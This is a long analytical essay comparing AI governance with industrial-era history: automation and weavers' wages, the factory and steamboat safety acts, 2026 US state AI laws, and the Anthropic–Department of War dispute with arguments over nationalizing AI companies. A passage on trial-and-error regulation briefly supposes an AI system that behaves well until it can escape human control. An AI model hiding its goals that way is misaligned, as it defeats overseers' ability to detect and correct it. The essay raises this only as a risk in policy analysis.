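The weavers' collapse may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, a leading economist of the day. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his main book, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor."

Acemoglu and Johnson explain how machines can raise a firm's average output per worker without raising wages. An employer decides whether to hire another worker by how much that worker would add. In a highly automated mill, output per worker is very high, but one more worker may add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay.

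Automation can still raise wages if it increases the need for work that machines can't do, as when cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. From the 1830s railways needed drivers, signalmen and clerks, and later factories needed people to design, maintain and repair their machines. Some new tasks seem to have appeared earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson think, since in Crafts's figures the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

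They add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and for much of the period the law barred workers from bargaining together. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, had few lawful ways to object. Wages rose steadily only as new tasks multiplied, and later gains came alongside wider voting rights and stronger unions. These changes overlapped, and Allen's capital shortage ended at about the same time, so we can't tell from the British record how much each contributed.

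### If AI can also do the new tasks

Unlike industrialization, advanced AI might create new tasks that companies never need people to do, which is worrying for workers. A power loom could weave but couldn't keep a railway's accounts, so the railway had to hire a clerk. An AI system that learns to handle insurance claims can probably also do much of the office work that cheaper insurance creates.

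Allen's explanation for the recovery has the same weakness. In his model, investment eventually raised wages because capital and labor were poor substitutes. A new mill was useless without people to run it. If a data center can do the work by itself, workers face more competition as more data centers are built.

One reply is that people prefer some work to be done by humans. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, but fans still prefer to watch humans. Parents may want a person to teach their small children, and a defendant may want a human judge. If AI made other services cheap, people could spend more on these. But this preference only protects jobs if people will pay for it. Some people still like handwoven cloth, and Allen notes that the handloom eventually became a plaything for the middle class, but that kept very few weavers in work. Much office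 work is also invisible to customers, who are unlikely to care whether a person or a program checked their invoice.

Others reply that physical work will last longer, because AI has advanced much faster at writing and calculation than robots have at plumbing or nursing. AI could even increase demand for such work. If designing a building cost almost nothing, more people might want to build one, and electricians could earn far more than they do now. That would resemble the weavers' golden age, which lasted about twenty years. It might also end in a similar way, because high pay would attract newcomers and make even slow, clumsy robots worth buying. Electricians could have longer than the weavers did, since a robot that can rewire an old house is much harder to build than a loom, but their high pay would still end if robots eventually caught up.

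Acemoglu and Johnson think developers can choose a better direction by building AI that gives people better information for solving problems instead of replacing them. It might help a nurse recognize an unusual illness, for example. Such tools would help, but frontier AI companies are trying to match people at most intellectual work, and their customers can save more by replacing an employee than by assisting one. Workers whom AI could replace would gain little by threatening to strike, so they would have to rely on their votes, which most handloom weavers didn't have.

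### American jobs in 2026

In May 2026 The Economist found little sign of mass job losses. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a record share of working-age people had jobs and unemployment was about 5 percent. American graduates were having trouble finding work, but that had begun before ChatGPT.

In a survey cited by The Economist, Americans put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22 percent on average, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, expects the United States to add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, an increase of 3 percent.

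The Economist accepts that AI advances could make current data, and projections based on them, obsolete. An early effect might also not show up in employment totals. Models can now do many of the tasks that companies used to give to junior staff, so a company could stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The burden would then fall mainly on young people, unlike in the weavers' case, where existing workers stayed in the trade as their pay fell. People who already have jobs would keep them, but young people would lose a way to learn the work, and companies might later run short of experienced staff.

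The Economist suggests watching for American output per person to grow by more than 2.5 percent a year while wages stay weak and profits jump. It also expects any large disruption to show up in a recession, when companies have to make radical changes. These would be good signs of an economy-wide change, but they could come too late for the first occupations affected. During the Industrial Revolution, about a quarter of a million weavers lost most of their income while the average British wage barely moved. Pay and hiring among junior programmers or claims handlers would therefore probably give an earlier warning.

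## How did governments regulate industrialization?

Parliament did little for the handloom weavers, but it began to regulate the mills in 1802. Its first factory law covered only one group of children, and Parliament paid nobody to enforce such laws until 1833.

### Thirty-one years without inspectors

The early complaints about factories concerned disease. In January 1796 Thomas Percival, a doctor, warned the new Manchester Board of Health that fever spread quickly among children in the large cotton mills, and from them to their families and neighbors. His resolutions, which Hutchins and Harrison reprint in *A History of Factory Legislation*, also objected to night work and proposed asking Parliament for laws to govern all such mills.

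Parliament began by regulating the work of apprentices. Parish officials, who had to provide for orphans and other pauper children, sent many of them to mills as apprentices, where they worked for food and a bed but no wages. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 limited these children to 12 hours of work a day, phased out their night work and required some schooling. It passed easily because it looked like a small extension of the poor law. Its sponsor, Sir Robert Peel, was a mill owner who said that his own mills were badly mismanaged and that he had no time to fix them.

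The law was soon out of date. Owners had wanted apprentices because water-powered mills often stood in remote valleys with few families nearby. Once they had steam engines, they could build in towns and hire children who lived with their parents, and who were not covered by the limit on hours.

Enforcement was also weak. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two visitors to check the mills. Some visitors did their duty, but the historian Joanna Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes how, over time, magistrates appointed fewer visitors and fewer owners registered their mills. Innes still thinks the law mattered, because later reformers could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions.

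Robert Owen, who had cut working hours at his own mill, drafted a bill to cover all large textile mills, ban work under the age of ten, limit everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day and create paid inspectors. Opponents replied that regulation would drive the industry abroad and leave the workers with nothing. The much weaker act that passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, allowed 12 hours a day for anyone under 16 and left enforcement to the magistrates.

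Many magistrates were friends or relatives of mill owners, or owned mills themselves. In 1825 Parliament barred owners and their fathers and sons from hearing complaints under the act, and in 1831 it added their brothers. But magistrates heard few complaints. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could report a violation. An informer could collect half the fine, but would probably lose his job and be unable to find another in the district. Many workers also had a reason to keep quiet, because adult spinners often hired the children who assisted them and earned more by keeping them late.

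Competition made it hard for even a well-meaning owner to shorten the working day. Charles Turner Thackrah, a surgeon in Leeds, described in 1831 how the dinner hour had shrunk. One large manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to return five minutes early, and other mills copied him. Five minutes became ten, and then workers began eating breakfast at their machines. The extra output lowered the price of the goods, so no owner could afford to restore the old hours by himself. An AI company has a similar problem if it wants to spend six more months testing a model while its rivals release theirs.

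This also explains why some manufacturers came to support regulation. When a royal commission investigated the mills in 1833, the owners who most wanted government inspectors already ran their mills for shorter hours and wanted their competitors to do the same. The commission adopted their idea. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, the fight over voting reform and the campaign against slavery had also strengthened support for factory laws.

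### What the inspectors achieved

The Factory Act of 1833 applied to most textile mills. It limited the youngest workers to nine hours a day and 48 a week. This limit first covered children under 11 and was extended in steps to those under 13. Parliament admitted in the act, reproduced in Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833*, that people had evaded earlier laws partly because there were no proper officers to enforce them. It therefore created posts for four inspectors, who could enter any working mill by day or night, question people under oath, demand records of working hours and impose fines.

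Four inspectors were too few to watch every mill. Parliament's history counts 4,000 mills, while History of OSH, a website on workplace safety, gives about 3,000. Inspectors also could not be sure how old a child was, because Britain had no national register of births until 1837. Instead, a surgeon had to certify that the child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old.

Child labor still fell. Children under 13 made up 13.4 percent of textile workers in 1835 and 4.7 percent in 1838, according to figures that the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle takes from inspectors' returns. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the law. Clark Nardinelli argues that small fines and weak enforcement amounted to a low tax on hiring children. Others give more weight to rising incomes or to heavier machines that needed adults. Incomes and machines may account for the decline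 over the whole century, but they don't explain a fall of almost two-thirds in three years. The nine-hour limit began to cover 12-year-olds in early 1836, and this timing suggests that the law had an effect. The actual fall may have been smaller than the reported one, since parents and owners could lie about children's ages.

The decline in child labor did not last. In 1844 Parliament cut the working day of children under 13 to six and a half hours but lowered the minimum age to eight. Owners could now use one group of children in the morning and another in the afternoon, and by 1869 the share of workers under 13 was back up to 10.4 percent.

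The 1844 act also required owners to fence dangerous machinery and limited women to 12 hours a day. An 1847 law reduced the limit to 10 hours for women and anyone aged 13 to 18. According to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, owners then exploited unclear wording about when the working day began and ended, and Parliament had to pass more laws to stop them. Parliament did not extend the rules to all factories with 50 or more workers until 1867, 65 years after the first act.

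### Exploding steamboats

Steam boilers provide better evidence of whether a regulation worked, because people counted the explosions. In the United States, steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers used high-pressure engines, which were cheap and powerful but dangerous. Several states passed inspection laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws were nearly useless because they applied only to travel within each state.

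In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The federal government responded by paying the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, which may have been the first federal grant for scientific research. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

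Congress didn't pass a steamboat safety law until 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Explosions had also killed four members of Congress since 1831. The law required an inspection every six months but did not say what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection, their only income from the job, so they had little reason to fail a boat. In the eight months before Congress replaced the law in 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

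The 1852 law created a federal inspection service, which could license engineers and order repairs. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its normal working level. A weak boiler would leak or crack during this test without exploding, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested both laws with new estimates of how far people traveled on the western rivers. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

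| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before federal law took effect | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law had a large effect on the rate of explosions, while the 1838 law had no measurable effect. The rate fell by about three-quarters after each law, but boats had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders improved their engines and crews gained experience, and the analysis allowed for that trend. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual rate was nearly two-thirds lower.

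Some of that reduction may have had other causes. Around 1850, steamboats began using glass gauges that showed the water level and pumps that kept the boiler full at the dock, where most explosions happened. The government had also just printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Even so, the sharp change after 1852 makes it likely that the pressure tests saved many lives.

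### Private inspection in Britain

Britain regulated boilers on trains and passenger ships but not those in mills, where explosions mostly killed workers. Many of the people in charge of mill boilers barely understood them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes men who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Coroners held inquests after fatal explosions, but jurors rarely understood engineering and almost always ruled the deaths accidental.

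In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users formally set up an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection." Companies soon began to sell boiler insurance that included inspection. The association at first refused to offer insurance because it thought insured owners would become careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected blew up.

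Inspected boilers had a good safety record. But inspection was voluntary, and by 1870 it covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. Owners who paid for inspection tended to be careful already. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept using boilers that insurers had rejected.

A parliamentary committee considered compulsory boiler inspection in 1870 and 1871 but rejected it, fearing that owners would stop feeling responsible for safety. Its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Parliament did not act until 1882, when it gave the Board of Trade power to investigate explosions, including those that killed nobody. Deaths had already been falling since about 1870, although the number of boilers was rising fast. Bartrip's possible reasons include stronger steel, better riveting and private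 inspection. British boilers became safer without compulsory inspection, but an annual pressure test might have prevented hundreds of earlier deaths.

### Soldiers and export bans

Governments also used force to protect the new machines. In 1811 stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire, who called themselves Luddites, began smashing the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. The movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The British government sent about 12,000 troops, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes that included murder, robbery and an attack on a mill.

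Many of the Luddites, who are famous for opposing technology, wanted regulation. Yorkshire cloth finishers had asked Parliament to enforce an old law against one of the machines that threatened their jobs, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809. The stocking-makers supported a bill in 1812 to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. In August 1819, a few weeks after the second factory act became law, troops broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate the crowd at perhaps 60,000 people. Parliament protected some children in the mills, but it would not let workers decide which machines an owner could use.

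Britain also tried to keep its technology from other countries. A 1719 law banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. People often evaded these laws. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept recruiting British workers and acquiring machines throughout the century. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States after memorizing the designs and helped build a successful spinning mill in Rhode Island.

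Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from government records that Britain's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843. For those 19 years, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his former employer could not freely ship there. Today's controls on AI chips cover hardware, which an engineer can't reproduce from memory alone, but they don't stop engineers from moving abroad.

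### When trial and error works

Parliament made rules about particular dangers, such as long hours for children and unfenced machines, but never passed a law about steam power or machinery as a whole. It usually acted after people had been hurt, and it changed the rules when they failed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that governments similarly regulate harmful uses of AI.

This could work well for many of AI's harms. If a hiring program rejects good applicants or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, each mistake affects a limited number of people, and there will be enough mistakes for a regulator to learn from. But they are hard to notice. Everyone nearby knows when a boiler explodes, but someone who doesn't get a job may never find out that a program made the decision. Regulators will therefore need access to companies' records, as the factory inspectors had.

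Trial and error is much more dangerous if a single mistake could be irreversible. The worst steamboat explosion, on the *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,100 people, 13 years after Congress had introduced pressure tests. Regulation had failed, but the explosion endangered only the people on board, and inspectors could still learn from it. If AI helped someone start a worldwide epidemic, a better rule afterward would come too late for millions of people, and if people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never be able to make another rule.

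One reply is that small disasters usually come before large ones. The first person to use AI to make a biological weapon may well be incompetent, and the failed attempt would be a warning. This seems reasonable, and it is a good argument for investigating incidents that hurt nobody, as the Board of Trade began to do with boilers in 1882. But loss of control might come without a smaller disaster to learn from, because an AI system that understood its situation and had the goal of escaping human control could behave well until nobody could stop it.

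Slow lawmaking is another problem. Congress took 14 years to replace the weak steamboat law with an effective one. California's law on frontier AI companies took effect in January 2026, so if replacing it took as long, the new law would arrive in 2040. Lawmakers do react faster now. Parliament passed the first factory act 31 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, while California passed its AI law within three years of ChatGPT's release. But a test designed for one AI model may be useless for a model released two years later, whereas a good steamboat test stayed useful for years because engines had settled into a standard design by the end of the 1830s.

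### The new AI laws

American states have again acted before Congress. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe three state laws for the largest AI developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
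| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These state AI laws will probably reach further than the early steamboat laws. A boat could leave Alabama's jurisdiction by crossing the state line, but an AI company that wants customers in New York has to follow New York's law wherever it trains its models. A published safety framework also helps people in states with no such law.

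The laws could still become outdated, as the 1802 act did. New York's covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes sense while only rich companies can build the most dangerous models. As costs fall, a small company outside the law's scope may be able to build an equally dangerous one. The fines are also low. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Mill owners found it profitable to risk fines of a few pounds, and an AI company might also risk a fine if obeying the law meant delaying a product.

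Illinois comes closest to factory inspection by requiring outside auditors to check a company's conduct. The value of these audits will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, for example, depended on fees from the owners they inspected. It will also depend on what the auditors measure. They can check whether a company did what its safety framework promised, but a company can write a weak framework and follow it perfectly. The inspectors of 1852 had a test that a bad boiler would fail, and nobody has yet invented an equivalent for AI models.

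The European Union tried to write more of its rules in advance. Its AI Act of 2024 has detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose employees. The first of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The same amendment responded to a harm that had already happened many times by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply in about four months.

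## Should the state take over AI companies if AI resembles the bomb?

The state laws on AI leave the most capable models in private hands, but no government would leave nuclear warheads there. If AI resembles the bomb, that seems to call for nationalization, the transfer of private companies or their key assets to state ownership. This was mostly a subject for essays until 2026, when the US government tried to force an AI company to change the terms on which it sold its model.

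### Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Claude's terms of use for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human supervision.

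In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Both sides accept the court's account of what followed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

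Surveillance was the harder issue, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. People have had some protection because no agency had enough staff to study all of them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to use AI instead, with a model looking at one frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million security cameras. At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the units in which a model reads its input) and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera would cost about $315 a year and all of them about $30 billion. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Patel assumes, the total would drop to about $300 million two years later.

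On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage American systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was necessary.

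Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the department use its models for classified work.

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no prior chance to respond. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes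 the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The third judge, Karen Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Lin seems to have the stronger argument on sabotage. Anthropic's limits were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them or even see how the department used Claude. The majority in Washington was partly concerned that Claude itself might refuse an order because of how Anthropic had trained it. That could happen, but the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

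On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By September 11, the Pentagon was already about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

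### The argument for taking control

People who think that the government was bound to do something like this, or worse, rely on a short argument:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive military power, as the atomic bomb did.
2. No state leaves decisive military power in the hands of a private company.
3. So the state will take control of the companies that build advanced AI.

Some people conclude that the state should take over AI companies, not just that it will. Governments do many things they shouldn't, so this conclusion needs the further premise that state control would turn out better than the alternatives.

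Leopold Aschenbrenner made both versions of the argument in 2024. In Situational Awareness he called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine letting Uber develop the atomic bomb. He presented this mainly as a forecast and expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that the project need not put AI researchers on the military payroll. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily and then work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

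But Aschenbrenner also thinks the government ought to be in charge. A chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the state. The army could do that today, he says, but courts, laws and centuries-old customs, including generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders, restrain it. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

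This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the restraints on the army would survive the change. Generals can refuse an illegal order because the army needs people to carry it out. Patel's example is the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, when East German border guards would not shoot their fellow citizens. AI soldiers and analysts that obeyed every instruction would remove this restraint just as the state gained more power than it had ever had.

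Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery the week after Anthropic's deadline passed, starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally. He writes that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that unless Anthropic leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, it should expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

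Thompson is describing how states behave, and in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) he stresses that he is not endorsing the department's conduct. He writes that he wants Anthropic to survive as an American champion, and he grants that today's models don't rival the military. But he would rather leave the power with an elected government than with Amodei, and he wants Congress to pass new laws to deal with surveillance.

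Amodei's remark doesn't fully support the conclusion Thompson draws from it. Amodei was talking about sending a dangerous technology to a rival country. Someone can oppose selling jet engines to North Korea without thinking that the government must control General Electric.

The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, reaches Thompson's conclusion with a more general argument. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* he argues that a state that a private group can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. In his view, this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If one company controlled superintelligence, its head would in effect rule the world, while several such companies would be rival warlords.

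A more modest case for the government does not depend on superintelligence. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal. It accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a company may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Patel makes much the same argument, although he joined a brief supporting Anthropic. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if he decided that Congress hadn't authorized a war, and says that as defense secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too.

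That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, but it doesn't justify forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, much less a takeover. Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks the military should probably never have accepted Anthropic's conditions. But he objects that a government that ruins companies for refusing its terms has in principle abolished private property.

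Another case for nationalization comes from the left, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman has made it. The left has reasons for public ownership that are unrelated to the bomb. If AI takes over much of the work people do, its owners could collect a large share of the country's income, and voters cannot dismiss a board of directors the way they can dismiss a government. But a nationalized AI company would probably answer to the president, and in 2026 the president's administration wanted the limits on surveillance removed. Anyone who supports public ownership to protect citizens would need a public owner that the president could not simply command.

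### The reply from industrialization

Patel thinks that Aschenbrenner and Thompson have chosen the wrong precedent. In his view, AI is more like industrialization than the bomb because it is a general-purpose technology. Industrialization mattered at least as much to military power as the bomb did, so by Thompson's logic, Patel says, the government could have requisitioned any factory, dictated terms to any manufacturer and destroyed any business that refused. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons. He wants AI law to do the same, banning destructive uses such as cyberattacks and limiting what the government itself may do with AI.

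The chemical industry is a good example of what he has in mind. It made dyes and fertilizers, but also the poison gases of the First World War. Governments eventually agreed, in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to ban the weapons and to let inspectors into commercial plants that handle the most worrying ingredients, without nationalizing the industry.

But AI may not separate cleanly into civilian and military parts. Jack Clark of Anthropic has compared it to a factory that makes everything, including weapons. A government that wanted to stop the production of nerve gas could look for particular plants and chemicals, and leave shoe factories alone. If the same factory could make both shoes and nerve gas, a ban on nerve gas would be hard to enforce without somebody inside the factory. Clark's comparison therefore counts against Patel's plan to regulate only harmful uses. It doesn't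 favor Thompson either, because the army would be an odd choice to run a factory that makes mostly civilian goods. It seems to support inspecting AI companies instead.

Patel's other reply is that a government has a weak case for overriding one company's rights to get a vital capability if half a dozen competitors would sell it the same thing. Events supported this argument. Hegseth himself mentioned the other vendors, OpenAI signed within hours of the deadline, and moving the classified work took about seven months.

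If the government can always find another supplier, one company also cannot protect the public from mass surveillance by refusing to supply AI, as Patel admits. He expects that within a year of any refusal, many developers will be able to match the withheld models, and one of them will be willing to supply the government. He concludes that only laws and political norms can keep the government from using AI this way.

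He also concedes that if only one organization could build armies of robots and superhuman hackers, and its lead seemed insurmountable, it "would not be acceptable" for that organization to be a private company. He differs from Thompson mainly because he expects many capable competitors at every stage of production.

Competition among AI companies would not reassure Smith much, since his warlords are competitors too. He is right if each company could defeat the army, because they would then threaten the state however fiercely they competed. But if they sell nearly the same model and have no such power, they can keep one another in check as ordinary businesses do, and the state can buy from all of them. In late 2026, the leading American companies have similarly capable models, Chinese developers give away models that are only some months behind, and none of them could defeat an army. Patel's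 picture therefore fits present conditions better, but AI that speeds up AI research could put one company far ahead, so his concession may still matter.

### Who owned the bomb, and who built it

Both sides appeal to what governments have done before. The Manhattan Project paid for new plants, owned them and hired companies to run them. It took over very few existing businesses. DuPont built and operated Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee and gave up any patents, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran the electromagnetic plant and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. The University of California managed Los Alamos.

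The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a legal monopoly on owning fissile material and the plants that produced it in quantity. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Contractors still ran the plants for the new Atomic Energy Commission, with General Electric replacing DuPont at Hanford.

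The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a limited precedent for AI because the government already owned almost everything the act reserved to it. A similar monopoly on AI would mean taking models, data centers and perhaps staff contracts from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. A takeover would also risk losing AI's many private customers, a problem that did not arise with the bomb.

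The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology began to loosen once the technology had a civilian use. By the early 1950s Britain and the Soviet Union were working on nuclear power stations, American companies wanted to enter the business, and the secrets mattered less because other countries had discovered or stolen them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under license. The government owned the reactor fuel until 1964, and it has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

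American history therefore supports a narrower claim than the second step of the argument. The state insisted on commanding its nuclear weapons and owning the material in them, but it let private companies make the weapons and licensed others to sell nuclear electricity. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing, also a private company, developed the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. He uses this example to show that civilian industry would survive a government project, and it also shows that a state can get a decisive weapon from a company without taking the company over. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* makes a related objection, accepting that AI will be essential to military competition but denying that a state takeover follows.

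AI differs from a bomber in a way that supports Aschenbrenner's argument. Boeing no longer had a B-29 after delivering it to the Army. An AI company that delivers a model to the Army keeps the model too, and can run as many copies as its chips allow. A contract that gives the Army full control of its own copies gives it no control over the company's. This hardly matters while models are useful but not decisive. If they became decisive, ordinary defense contracting would not be enough, and the state would at least want to know what the company was doing with its copies.

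State ownership did not make the nuclear industry careful. In a secret test in December 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, and people living downwind did not find out until 1986. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because its duty to promote nuclear power conflicted with its duty to police it. A government that owned the leading AI company and was racing China would face the same pressure to overlook its own safety problems, and it could classify the evidence.

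### Commandeering in wartime

Patel's account of industrialization is too generous to free societies, which in wartime have claimed something close to the power he describes. Britain's Munitions of War Act of 1915 allowed the government to take control of private arms factories, cap their profits and stop their workers from leaving without permission. The US Navy took over private radio stations when the United States entered the First World War in 1917, and President Wilson took over the railroads at the end of that year.

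These seizures were temporary. The railroads' owners received rent based on their earlier earnings and got the lines back in March 1920. The Navy wanted to keep control of radio after the war, but Congress refused. AI companies could not count on the same treatment, because the end of a war usually provides a clear date for handing things back, and a government that seized AI companies to stay ahead of China might never reach one.

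American presidents also can't seize an industry just by declaring an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders first. It is much less clear whether the act could compel a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered, and Hegseth did not test this.

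Wilson took the railroads because competing lines had become so jammed that supplies could not reach the ports, and Truman took the mills because he expected steel production to stop. Neither president could have got what he needed from another supplier, but the Department of War could. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, and the appeals court mentioned an "active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the designation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But the war did not create a shortage of AI. By the causal test, a takeover would resemble the wartime seizures much more closely if one company had a model that the military needed and nobody else could supply.

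### Between a contract and a takeover

Governments have many choices short of nationalization, and most of them have a precedent.

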